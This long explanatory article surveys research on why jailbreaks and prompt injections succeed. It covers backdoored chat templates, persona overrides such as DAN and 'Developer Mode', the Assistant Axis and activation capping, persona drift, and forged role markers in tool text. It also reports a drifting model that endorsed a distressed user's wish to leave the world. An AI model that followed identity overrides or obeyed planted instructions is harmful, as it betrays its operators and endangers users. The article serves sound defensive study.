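The table slightly exaggerates how much easier the template attack is than the attacks in the first column. Poisoning pretraining doesn't require access to the developer's systems either, only text on the web that the developer later collects. The template attack also depends on someone choosing the attacker's file, and people who use a model through its developer's own website never load such a file.

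Message filters do badly against tampered templates because the hidden instruction doesn't arrive in a message. Fogel and colleagues tried four defenses against prompt injection on agents with tampered templates, and only one made a large difference. It cut the attack's success rate on one model from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

Unlike the weights, the template is readable. Fogel and colleagues mainly advise extracting it from the downloaded file and comparing it with the template that the original developer publishes. Their tool first compares the templates' hashes, short fingerprints that change if any character changes. If the hashes differ, the tool shows the differences between the templates line by line. They recommend running this check automatically before a model goes into use.

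A matching hash shows only that the template is the developer's own, and the weights need a separate check. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because organizations often customize templates for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions or safety rules. Fogel and colleagues think this would cause too many false alarms for the check to work at scale. The check seems manageable for a library that runs one model, since Fogel and colleagues' backdoors added fewer than ten lines to the template.

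They also suggest that platforms scan for templates that check the user's words for a specific phrase and insert instructions if they find it. This would have caught both files they examined for this purpose, but an attacker who expected the scan could disguise the code. For now, people who download models have little protection. Hugging Face's automatic scans raised no warning about a poisoned file that the researchers uploaded and later removed. When they reported the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its platform. LM Studio, which makes an app for running models on a personal computer, replied that users are responsible for what they download.

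A tampered template is best classed as an attack through the language interface, because the model only reads an extra instruction. But like an altered model, it can affect every conversation and lasts until someone replaces the file.

### Is the weakness in the weights anyway?

A good objection to drawing this distinction at all is that text affects a model only through its weights, and training put into those weights whatever tendency the text exploits. If a sentence about a new identity makes a model drop its refusals, the fault was there before anyone typed the sentence. On this view, every attack through the language interface exploits a trained weakness, and the distinction describes only what the attacker could reach, not why the attack worked.

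Some mathematics supports this. Let a layer compute *f*(*z*; *θ*), where *z* is its input and *θ* its weights, and suppose that a hostile text earlier in the conversation changes the input by Δ*z*. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) gives conditions under which some change to the weights would have exactly the same effect:

*f*(*z* + Δ*z*; *θ*) = *f*(*z*; *θ* + Δ*θ*)

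*Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) accordingly describes a continuum from short-lived prompts, through temporary changes to activations, to fixed weights.

*Learning without training* (2025) explains that the weight change matching a text's effect depends on the token the model is processing. In general, no single edit to the weights reproduces that effect exactly, though one can approximate it. The implied change also disappears once the text is no longer in the model's context, so a hostile message can act like an edit to the weights without actually changing them.

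Su and colleagues sent the same persona prompts, with 100 malicious requests, to two models before and after fine-tuning them on bad characters. Compliance rose from 0–1% to 45–81%. The researchers also built backdoored versions that took on a bad character only after a trigger. These complied with 44–95% of requests when given the trigger and a persona prompt, but refused at least 92% without the trigger. In one of the models, successful persona prompts and successful triggers both coincided with activity along the same "evil" direction. Su and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning, backdoors and persona jailbreaks can draw on one learned character.

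That is evidence of overlap, but it doesn't show a common cause. The researchers measured activations during the answers, so the "evil" direction may partly reflect the harmful content the model was already writing. They acknowledge that this part of their evidence is correlational. These persona prompts also had almost no success on models whose weights hadn't been changed, which counts against a broad reading. Other jailbreaks succeed on unaltered models, and this experiment doesn't show whether they use the same mechanism.

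The objection is still right that what an attacker can access is a separate question from why the attack works. Sometimes the trained weakness is a skill the developer wanted. Fogel and colleagues found that models which follow instructions more faithfully were also more vulnerable to tampered templates, though they don't claim to have shown that one causes the other. Developers can't simply train away instruction-following, because operators rely on it.

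The remaining distinction is mostly practical. It helps an investigator work out who could have carried out an attack and where to look for it. It also affects how far the harm can spread. If someone fine-tunes a downloaded model to be malicious, other copies are unaffected, but a jailbreak template that works on an unaltered model may work for everyone who uses that model. The text attack can therefore be the wider problem, even though each use of it is brief.

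The library could investigate a suspicious answer by giving the same text to a clean copy of the model and by running its own copy without the text. If both copies misbehave only when the text is present, the text is exploiting a weakness they share. If only the library's copy misbehaves, someone has probably altered its weights, its template or the software around it. The test can't distinguish a planted weakness from an accidental one if the model was poisoned during pretraining, because every copy would then have the same backdoor.

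## Why can a new identity weaken a model's refusals?

When the student tells the library's bot that it is now an AI with no rules, his message doesn't change the model's weights, so the tendency to refuse that it learned in training is still there. One explanation for why the message might still work is that this tendency belongs to a character. The developer trained the model to continue the turns of the Assistant, who declines certain requests. If the text suggests that a different character is speaking, such as a rebel AI from a story, the model may continue as that character, who would seldom refuse a request.

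Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the general form of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model* and do not claim it as original. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate many characters, because predicting the next line of a novel or a forum argument requires some understanding of the people in it. Later training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine how the finished system behaves.

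Marks and colleagues cite a side effect of training as part of their evidence. Models trained to slip security flaws into ordinary code also began to express a wish to harm people. This wider change did not appear when researchers reworded the training prompts to ask for flawed code. The persona account explains both results, since someone who adds security flaws unasked is probably malicious, while someone who adds them on request is only following instructions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete the account is.

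That evidence is about training. Extending it to identity overrides requires testing whether text alone can move a model away from the Assistant, and whether the model loses its safe behavior as a result.

### Finding the Assistant among 275 roles

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant in the activations of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, three open-weight models that anyone can download and inspect. They listed 275 roles, such as editor, jester, ghost and hive, and had a language model write five system prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role. The questions were chosen so that different characters would answer differently. Another language model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers dropped roles with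 too few usable responses.

For each remaining role, they averaged the activations in a given layer over all the tokens of the responses that expressed it. The resulting list of numbers is the role vector. They computed the same average for the model's default behavior, using the same questions with no system prompt or with one that told the model to answer as itself. If *a* is the default average and *r*₁ to *r*ₙ are the vectors for the roles that the model played fully, the Assistant Axis is

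*v* = *a* − (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ) / *n*

This is the direction in the model's activations from the average role to the Assistant. Projecting a response's activations onto it gives a number that is higher the more Assistant-like the model's internal state is.

Any two averages differ, so the formula would produce a direction even if the Assistant had no special place among the characters. In a separate, more convincing analysis, Lu and colleagues identified the direction that accounts for the most variation among the role vectors. In all three models, it ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default Assistant was only 3% of the way in from the evaluator end. On the next nine directions, the Assistant was well inside the range. The main direction also resembled the Assistant Axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer (1 means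 the same direction, 0 means unrelated).

Much of this structure seems to exist before chat training creates the Assistant. The base version of Gemma, which has had no chat training, has nearly the same main direction. When the researchers pushed base models along the axis and had them complete a sentence about their job, the completions more often described jobs such as therapist or consultant. This fits the idea that chat training builds on helpful human characters the model has already learned.

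### 1,100 persona jailbreaks

For the safety test, Lu and colleagues sampled 1,100 jailbreak attempts in 44 categories of harm from a 2023 dataset by Shah and colleagues. Each attempt pairs a system prompt, which assigns a persona likely to comply, with a question that invites a harmful answer. The attempts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. Without a persona, the same questions drew harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time.

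The gap probably overstates the effect of a new identity. Some questions are harmless on their own. For example, one asks how the speaker maintains a collection discreetly, and only the persona prompt reveals that the collection consists of intimate images shared without consent. The personas were also in the system prompt, which gave them an operator's authority.

Steering gives better evidence because the text stays the same. The researchers added a multiple of the axis to the activations at a middle layer, at every token. Pushing the models toward the Assistant reduced harmful responses significantly, and pushing them away from it increased harmful responses slightly. Steering toward the Assistant increased refusals only a little, and only in some models. More often, the model answered the question harmlessly instead of refusing. For example, when Llama played an extremist and was asked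 how to disrupt businesses, it suggested vandalism before steering, but boycotts and reports to regulators after.

A second team has reproduced the main measurement. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B from 30 roles and 50 questions, and it had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one. They then prepended an old persona jailbreak to 315 harmful requests in each of nine languages. The model gave clear, useful help 51.1% of the time. Steering toward the Assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. This confirms the effect with a different jailbreak, though on one of the same three models.

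### Activation capping

Constant steering also pushes on responses that were fine already, and Anthropic, which supported the research, warns that this could damage a model's abilities. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which acts only when the projection falls below a floor. In each chosen layer, the software replaces the activations *h* as follows:

*h* ← *h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

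Here ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the projection on the axis, with *v* scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the floor. Suppose the projection is 0.5 and the floor is 2.0. The difference is −1.5, and subtracting −1.5 times *v* adds 1.5 units along the axis, which brings the projection up to 2.0. If the projection were 3.0, the difference would be positive, so the minimum would be zero and nothing would change. In both cases the rest of *h*, which carries most of the information about the subject of the conversation, stays the same.

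The researchers set the floor using the projections of 912,000 model responses, some given as the Assistant and some in other roles. A floor at the 25th percentile, which is about where the average Assistant response lies, worked best. Capping one layer was not enough, so they capped 8 of 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama, in both cases past the middle of the network. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

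Lu and colleagues report that capping cut harmful responses to the persona jailbreaks by nearly 60%, while Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. Scores on four capability tests (following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence) did not fall, and some settings raised a few of them slightly. But the researchers chose these settings from many for their results on the same measures, so capping might work somewhat less well against new attacks. Even a cut of 50% to 60% from success rates of 65% to 88% would leave roughly 26% to 44% of attempts successful, so capping is only a partial defense.

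The floor also depends on the language. Yoo and colleagues extracted a separate axis for Qwen in each of 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, and languages with less text on the web tended to differ more. In all 30 languages other than English, the model's default state lay below the English floor, so an English cap would alter normal answers in those languages, most of all in the ones with the least text. The team used machine translations that no person had checked, but a repeat of the Swahili extraction agreed with the first at 0.886, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

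Capping requires access to the activations, so the library could add it to a model that it runs on its own computers. If the library uses a model through a developer's service, only the developer could add it. Lu and colleagues list making the method practical for real products among the problems still to solve.

### Drift without an attacker

An identity override is deliberate and usually happens in a single message, whereas in persona drift a model moves away from the Assistant persona during a conversation, which can happen without an attack.

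Lu and colleagues had other language models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with code, and mostly did so when helping with writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. People checked whether the transcripts seemed natural, but real users may behave differently.

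The meaning of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response landed on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the response had moved from the previous one. "Drift" is therefore not quite the right word, since it suggests steady movement. A model can end up far from the Assistant because the user keeps sending messages of the kind that put it there, such as demands that it describe its inner experience.

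By the same logic, a few ordinary requests can reverse this shift. In one conversation, the user first told Qwen to play a broker of inside information. Qwen's projection dropped, and it began giving unethical advice. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, the projection returned to the normal range. In half of the reruns, Qwen then refused to answer a question about obtaining a fake passport.

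A model's distance from the Assistant moderately predicts harmful answers. The researchers created 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model played some role and answered an innocent question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The first answer's position on the axis correlated with the rate of harmful second answers at a magnitude of 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Models near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers. Further out, the role mattered a great deal. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but models playing a demon complied more often. A new identity therefore makes harmful behavior possible but doesn't guarantee it, which is why attackers choose their characters with some care.

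Drift can harm users who wanted nothing harmful. In a simulated conversation with a user in distress, Llama first described itself as an assistant, later claimed a special bond with the user, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same messages with capping, the model identified the signs of distress and suggested turning to other people as well.

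*ContextEcho* (2026) measured long coding sessions with 23 frontier models (the most capable available) from 10 organizations and found substantial drift in some of them. Lu and colleagues probably did not see this because their coding conversations were too short. Compressing the earlier conversation to save space did not reliably undo the drift, but inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the models' usual manner. The drift mostly affected the models' tone and how they described themselves, so it does not show that they refused less. Drift can also start quickly. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which an older Llama model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

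Models also tend to revert from an assigned persona to their default identity. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) examines agents that do this once the persona is no longer in the system-level instructions, even though it is still in the conversation. The talking owl on the library's children's page may therefore become an ordinary assistant again if its description drops out of the system prompt.

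### More than one direction

In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) found that the direction in the activations that governs refusal was almost at right angles to the Assistant Axis in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with cosine similarities of −0.118 and −0.060. If safe behavior were simply closeness to the Assistant, the two directions should point roughly the same way.

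They nonetheless found a strong link between refusal and a different persona direction, which they obtained by comparing the models' activations when instructed to be compliant and when instructed to be the opposite. They added this direction at layer 20 while the models read 313 harmful requests, then tried several ways of restoring the refusals.

| What the researchers did | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
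|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Added the compliant direction | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Added it, and strengthened refusal in an early layer | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Added it, and strengthened refusal at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Added it, and removed it again at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Added it, and removed a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Strengthening refusal helped when it was done late, but not early. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still produces an internal signal to refuse, but that the persona keeps this signal from affecting the answer. The recovery at layer 22 is a fairer test than the paper's headline result, a recovery to 96.8% in Llama. The headline result comes from removing the direction at the same layer where the researchers had just added it, which mostly cancels their own intervention.

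Llama rarely refused under the compliant persona, but many of its answers were not useful, since 56% of its responses were degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly harmful. Also, "compliant" is by definition close to the opposite of "refusing", so the experiment is weaker evidence about identities such as a pirate or a rebel AI, which influence refusal less directly.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) comes closer to a real attack because its persona direction came from role-play text wrapped around harmful requests. This direction was also distinct from refusal, with a cosine similarity of −0.30. In Falcon-Mamba, the attack still succeeded 30.0% of the time when refusal alone was strengthened, and 17.5% when the persona direction was also suppressed. Suppressing the persona direction alone barely helped. The combined method was weaker in Mistral-7B, where it reduced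 success from 86.0% to 51.0%. Refusal itself may not be a single thing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 refusal directions and finds that the kind of refusal a model writes, such as a claim that it is unable to help, depends on which direction the researchers use.

The change of character is also incomplete. *Many Are My Names* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recurring features, to find those that produce the Assistant's typical traits. On average, these features were active in 81.8% of samples when the model spoke as the Assistant and in 56.6% when it played a role. In every role, at least one was active nearly all the time. A model playing a pirate is still the Assistant to a fair degree, which may be one reason so many role-play requests are harmless.

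One experiment shows that a model can still judge harmful answers well when its main persona fails. In *Split Personality Training* (2026), researchers gave a model a second, "honest" persona that reviews what the main one has written. In 30 jailbreak attempts aimed only at the main persona, the reviewer never approved a harmful answer. When an automated tool attacked the reviewer as well, it succeeded after an average of four attempts, so the safe behavior again depended on a persona that text could break.

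A new identity can also make a model more careful. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of jailbreaks from 53.2% to 70.9%. The persona explanation predicts this result, but a simpler explanation is possible, because describing a safety monitor in the prompt is close to telling the model to refuse.

### Attacks that need no new character

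The persona explanation covers only some jailbreaks. A request in code, or one followed by an optimized string of meaningless tokens, assigns no character, and the models in Lu and colleagues' test answered a few harmful questions without any persona. Such cases need other explanations, including the conflict between a model's training to be helpful and its training to be safe. That conflict may also help persona prompts succeed, because playing an assigned role is a way of following instructions.

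Even for persona attacks, the evidence from model internals comes from open models of modest size. Lu and colleagues note that none of their three models was a frontier model or had been trained to reason through a problem before answering. They also think a single linear direction probably misses part of the Assistant persona, some of which may be encoded in the weights without showing up clearly in the activations. If so, a model could score as strongly Assistant-like on the axis and still behave badly.

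It is harder to say whether a plain persona prompt still works on the strongest current models. *ContextEcho* shows that some of them drift in manner, which is different from giving harmful help. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, observe that stronger safeguards push attackers toward increasingly complex jailbreaks. That suggests that simple prompts, including personas, now work less often on well-defended systems, but it does not give a success rate for personas. The 65% to 88% that Lu and colleagues measured is a poor estimate of that rate, because they tested three undefended models with prompts that researchers had designed to break such models.

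## Why do reusable templates and imitated role markers work?

The template one visitor pasted into the library's chat forbade refusals and dictated how the answer began, but it gave the model no new character. The idea that refusals belong to the Assistant persona therefore does little to explain why such a template might work. It also doesn't explain why the model might obey the publisher's fake system message. That attack depends on the model treating text from a catalogue record as if it came from the library.

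### A fixed part and a slot

Copying a template saves an attacker effort only if the same wording works for many requests. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, tested about 30 attack methods on 32 harmful requests based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They then ran the three best methods on 317 requests they had not seen while designing the attacks, and the success rates were largely similar. One of the three was a role-play template from a public website where people shared and rated jailbreaks. On GPT-4, it succeeded for 75% of the first set of requests and 86% of the second.

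A fixed wording is also easy to recognize. A developer who has a copy can search incoming messages for it or train the model to refuse similar text. Wei and colleagues saw signs that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role-play. Every role-play template they tested failed on that model, including the one that did so well on GPT-4. Claude also refused a harmless control question inside these templates, so it was probably responding to the template rather than the request.

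That protection was narrow, because for each of the 32 requests, at least one of the methods tested still got a harmful answer from Claude. Published templates stay useful for only a limited time, but attackers rewrite them. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) reports that a detector trained on one month of data eventually became ineffective because the jailbreaks in circulation had changed.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

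Later papers still start from the explanation that Wei and colleagues proposed for all this, which has two parts.

Competing objectives, as they call them, arise because developers train one set of weights to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse certain requests. These objectives usually don't conflict, but a template can make them conflict. The forum template includes an instruction for how to begin the answer. The instruction looks harmless, and training has penalized the model for refusing harmless instructions, so the model complies. After an agreeable opening, a refusal is an improbable continuation, because people who begin by agreeing seldom decline in the next sentence, so the model goes on to answer the request.

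Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to what training optimizes. Their example is the method OpenAI published for InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. In simplified form, it adjusts the weights to maximize

*R* − *βD* + *γF*

where *R* is the score that the model's answers receive, *D* is how far the model has moved from its earlier version, *F* is how well it still predicts ordinary text, and *β* and *γ* set how much the last two count. Refusing a harmful request raises *R*. But *D* and *F* favor the model's old habits, including the habit of carrying on from whatever opening it finds. A larger model trained in the same way would face the same trade-off.

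To test whether the particular instructions mattered, the researchers changed only those instructions. When told to begin its reply with an agreeable opening, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of requests, compared with 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting and 3% when given the requests alone. A set of rules against refusing worked for 25% of requests, while reversing the rules worked for none. These results support the explanation, although with only 32 requests, the gap between 22% and 6% is about five requests. The dictated opening never worked on Claude.

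The other part is mismatched generalization. Pretraining includes almost every kind of text, while safety training uses a much smaller and more ordinary set of examples. A request can therefore arrive in a form, such as a code, that the model understands but wasn't trained to refuse. This implies that a more capable model can be easier to attack because it understands more. Wei and colleagues found that requests in one common text encoding got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo only 3% of the time, mostly because the model couldn't make sense of them. GPT-4 could read the encoding, and gave harmful answers 34% of the time. By contrast, the popular role-play template got harmful answers less often from GPT-4 (75%) than from GPT-3.5 Turbo (97%).

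Templates often exploit more than one of these weaknesses, and the most successful ones in the tests combined several simple techniques. Wei and colleagues point out that DAN, for instance, exploits instruction-following by giving the model many rules for playing the character, and exploits the tendency to continue text by requiring each answer to start with a label.

The evidence in *Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* has limits, which the paper acknowledges. The researchers could not see the weights or training data of GPT-4 or Claude, so their confirmation is indirect. They also used their two explanations, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, to design many of the attacks, and an attack can work for reasons its designer didn't have in mind. Mismatched generalization is especially hard to refute, because almost any successful attack can be explained afterwards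 as something safety training failed to cover. The comparison between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 is better evidence than most, because mismatched generalization implies which of the two should fail.

Later work has mostly refined the account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats it as a hypothesis and tries to make it more precise by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies mismatched generalization to combinations of techniques. It hypothesizes that a model may resist several techniques individually but fail when they are combined, because safety training never covered the combination.

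The larger change is that researchers now study the internals of open models, which Wei and colleagues had listed as future work. Zhong and Li, for example, found that a model's internal signal to refuse can persist even when its answer complies. This finding fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalization, because safety training had evidently covered the requests.

However, neither idea does much to explain why forged role markers work. The developer didn't train the model to refuse commands like the one in the publisher's record, to send readers to a certain bookshop. The bot should ignore that command only because of where it came from.

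### The same text in five markers

A bot might obey a fake system message because it mistakes the message for a real one, or it might correctly identify the text as coming from a catalogue record and obey anyway. Its answer would be the same in both cases, so Ye and colleagues developed role probes, which measure how a model internally represents the source of each token.

Their probes cover the system, user, assistant, tool and reasoning roles. The reasoning role is for the working notes, known as a chain of thought, that many current models write before they answer. These notes have their own markers, and the model is supposed to trust them and act on their conclusions.

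Ye and colleagues took 1,250 sequences of ordinary web text for each model and placed identical text in each of the five kinds of role marker. They recorded the model's activations for each token and trained a linear probe at every layer. The probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each role and converts the five sums into probabilities. Because the text was the same in every role, the probe could tell the roles apart only by the effect of the markers. A probe trained on real conversations would be harder to interpret, because it might learn to recognize the style of user messages rather than the effect of user markers.

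For a token *t* with activations *h*ₜ, the score for reasoning is

CoTness(*t*) = *P*(reasoning | *h*ₜ)

A high score means the activations resemble those that real reasoning markers produce. The researchers define Userness, Toolness and so on the same way.

They first applied the probes to a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's downloadable models. With the correct markers, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, while the user's text averaged 3% and the assistant's answers 5%. The probes had not been trained on conversations, so this result suggested they had learned something general. The researchers then changed the markers and kept the words the same.

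| Markers in the conversation | CoTness of the reasoning-style text |
|---|---|
| Correct ones | 85% |
| None | 83% |
| User markers around everything | 85% |

In the last case, the reasoning-style text scored only 2% as user text, although the markers assigned all of it to the user.

After testing one conversation, Ye and colleagues repeated the test with 200 real conversations and four models of 20 to 120 billion weights. This time they put users' messages inside tool markers, as if the text had come from a web page or a catalogue record. The text still scored 76% to 88% as user text and never more than 20% as tool text. They call this mismatch role confusion.

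Position and plain statements about the source also have this effect. Text scores lower as system text the later it appears, and inserting system markers made no difference. That may be why instructions near the end of a long system prompt have less influence. Among 212 wrappers around one fixed command, 24% contained a statement that the command came from the user, including every wrapper in the top 5% for Userness. PIAtlas lists a claim of authority in prose and the same claim in forged formatting as different techniques, but their effects inside the model may be much alike. Software that removes reserved tokens from incoming text would not remove the prose claim.

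A likely reason for role confusion is that style and role markers rarely conflict during training. In ordinary training conversations, text in user markers nearly always sounds like a user, so a model can learn to identify the speaker from either cue. The overlap that would have misled a probe may therefore mislead the model too. Role confusion when the two cues conflict would then be another case of mismatched generalization.

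The confusion is also correlated with successful attacks. Forged text succeeded 61% of the time when it kept the style of the role it imitated, and 10% of the time after a rewrite that removed the style but kept the argument. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) found that defenses that only add text to the prompt, such as warnings or a repeat of the user's instructions, largely failed against forged role markers.

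Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mainly by memorizing what known attacks look like, not by identifying where text comes from. Claude v1.3's refusals fit that description, since it refused even a harmless question when it was placed in a familiar attack template. Ye and colleagues expect such side effects to become more common. A model that learns to distrust anything resembling forged reasoning must also distrust some of its own reasoning, and one that learns to distrust requests to upload files will sometimes refuse a user who wants a file uploaded.

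### Does the confusion cause the failure?

A probe shows that certain information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it to decide what to do.

Ye and colleagues' strongest evidence is that the scores predict success. When they grouped 626 attempts with forged reasoning by CoTness, attempts succeeded 9% of the time in the lowest group and 90% in the highest. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest. The probes scored the injected text before the model wrote anything, so the model's harmful answer can't have produced the high score.

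Something else could still have caused both the internal score and the attacks' success, because the researchers changed the wording of the forged text rather than the score directly. Rewriting a text to remove a style may also make it less fluent or less emphatic. Forged text with absurd arguments succeeded almost as often as text with plausible ones (60% against 63%), which counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that the styled versions were just more persuasive.

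A direct test would change the internal signal and leave the text alone. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on small open models. The researchers put the same short command into two kinds of user message, requests to carry it out and requests to summarize a note containing it. A probe could distinguish commands that were instructions from commands that were data using the activations, with an AUROC of 0.924 for Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 for Llama-3.1-8B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case of one kind ranks above a randomly chosen case of the other, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers had reversed the link between role and quotation marks for this test, and a classifier that used only surface features, such as length and punctuation, scored 0.508.

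These models could therefore tell a command from a quotation when the user's request made the difference clear. This is consistent with the work of Ye and colleagues, whose tests put role markers in conflict with writing style, but it weakens the claim that models resist injections mostly from memory. A request to summarize a record may itself help the model treat the record as data.

Yu and colleagues then edited the activations. They took pairs of harmless requests, one calling for a weather tool and one for a calculator, and transferred only the part of the activations that lies along the role direction *d*, the average difference between instructions and data scaled to length 1:

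*h*′ = *h* + ⟨*h*ᴰ − *h*, *d*⟩ *d*

Here *h* comes from the request being edited and *h*ᴰ from the other one. In Qwen-2.5-7B, making the edit at layers 8 to 16 never changed the choice of tool, even though a probe could already detect the role there. Making it at layers 18 to 22 changed the choice 82% to 98% of the time, while transferring everything except the edited part changed it 4% to 7% of the time.

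This result is impressive but odd, because both requests were genuine instructions from a user, and a direction that carried only information about roles should have made little difference. By the later layers, the direction apparently carries information about the action as well. Yu and colleagues accept that the test shows the model is sensitive to an edit, but doesn't show how the unedited model makes its decision.

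Editing along the same direction did little to stop actual injections. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated office work and tool results contain planted commands, attacks on Qwen in a messaging environment succeeded 34.6% of the time. Editing along the role direction left that rate nearly unchanged. Editing along a direction obtained by comparing hijacked runs with runs in which the agent resisted lowered it to 21.2%. For Llama, the rate was 32.5% without edits, 31.6% with the role edit and 19.5% with the other edit.

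Directions that worked in one setting also did little in others. One that cut attacks through simple tool outputs from 85.2% to 15.4% barely helped in the messaging environment or against false entries in an agent's memory. If a single confusion about roles caused all these attacks, one correction might help with several of them. But the directions may just be imprecise, and they are not the ones Ye and colleagues' probes measure.

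### A second team's measurements

In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of Operant AI, a security vendor, adapted the role probes to two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They measured how strongly planted text resembled system text, not user text, so this is a related test rather than a replication. For each model, they compared 2,000 attacks with 1,000 harmless inputs and calculated AUROC separately for successful and failed attacks.

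| What the method measures | Qwen, successful attacks | Qwen, failed attacks | Gemma, successful attacks | Gemma, failed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to system text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention shifting to the planted text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Presence of an injection | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

The role score was higher for successful attacks on both models, as we would expect from role confusion. The detector trained to notice injections scored successful attacks lower, probably because a blatant injection is easy both to detect and to reject. But the attention measure separated successful attacks from harmless inputs better than the role score did. Role confusion may be only one reason planted text influences a model, or attention may reflect that influence at a later stage.

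To get enough successes, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks with versions that presented the planted command as more authoritative. This complicates the result, because that wording alone could increase the resemblance to system text. These replacements make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma. They probably don't explain the Qwen result, since they make up only 53 of the 800 successes there and the gap between successful and failed attacks is larger.

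Gupta and Tembey also warn that differences in wording or length might explain some of the scores. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, in tests with agents that operate a computer, a baseline reached a perfect score in two settings without using the model's activations. It used only four facts about each input, one of them the change in prompt length. Training on identical text protects Ye and colleagues' probes from this problem, but not the comparison between successful and failed attacks, because those texts differ.

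There is therefore good evidence that models misperceive roles. Several open models represent a text's role largely according to its style, and imitating that style makes attacks more successful. It is plausible, but less certain, that the internal role score causes the model to obey.

### Does role confusion cover persona attacks?

A role in this sense is a source of text, while a persona is a character that the model plays. The student who told the library's bot that it was an AI with no rules was a user, wrote like one, and had his message placed inside user markers, so all the cues to his role agreed. The bot could have gone along with him without mistaking who was speaking.

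Ye and colleagues tested forged reasoning and commands planted in tool results, and they leave open whether other kinds of attack work the same way. They also suggest that outside text might affect the model's persona even when it doesn't imitate anyone. An enthusiastic product page, for example, might make the assistant more enthusiastic and more inclined to recommend the product.

Some attacks probably involve both role confusion and a change of character. If an attacker invents an earlier answer in which the assistant broke its rules, the model may mistake that answer for its own, which is role confusion. Ye and colleagues note that past assistant text also influences the persona of later answers, so the invented answer could change the character too. The publisher's fake system message could work similarly, since it imitates a message from the library's system and announces a mode without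 the usual rules.

Researchers could test this by measuring both role scores and position on the Assistant Axis for the same persona prompts. If the prompts moved the model away from the Assistant while their text still scored as ordinary user text, role confusion would not explain why they worked.

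## Which cases have been documented?

Ordinary users began sharing identity overrides online within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Later cases involve spies, thieves, and AI agents with access to files and email. In many, the attacker lied about a person's identity or the purpose of the work, and the model kept its own identity.

### DAN and Developer Mode, 2022–2023

The best-known early prompt is DAN, which circulated as a template. On February 6, 2023, CNBC reported on a version that threatened ChatGPT's rule-free alter ego with death if it refused. "Developer Mode" prompts, which also circulated as templates, claim that the model is running in a special mode without its usual restrictions.

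Developer Mode and a villain template called Evil Confidant give the model a new identity, but they also dictate how the answer must begin, as DAN does. According to Damianakis and Psounis, they also declare the model's rules void. When one of these prompts worked, its success therefore didn't show how much the new identity had contributed.

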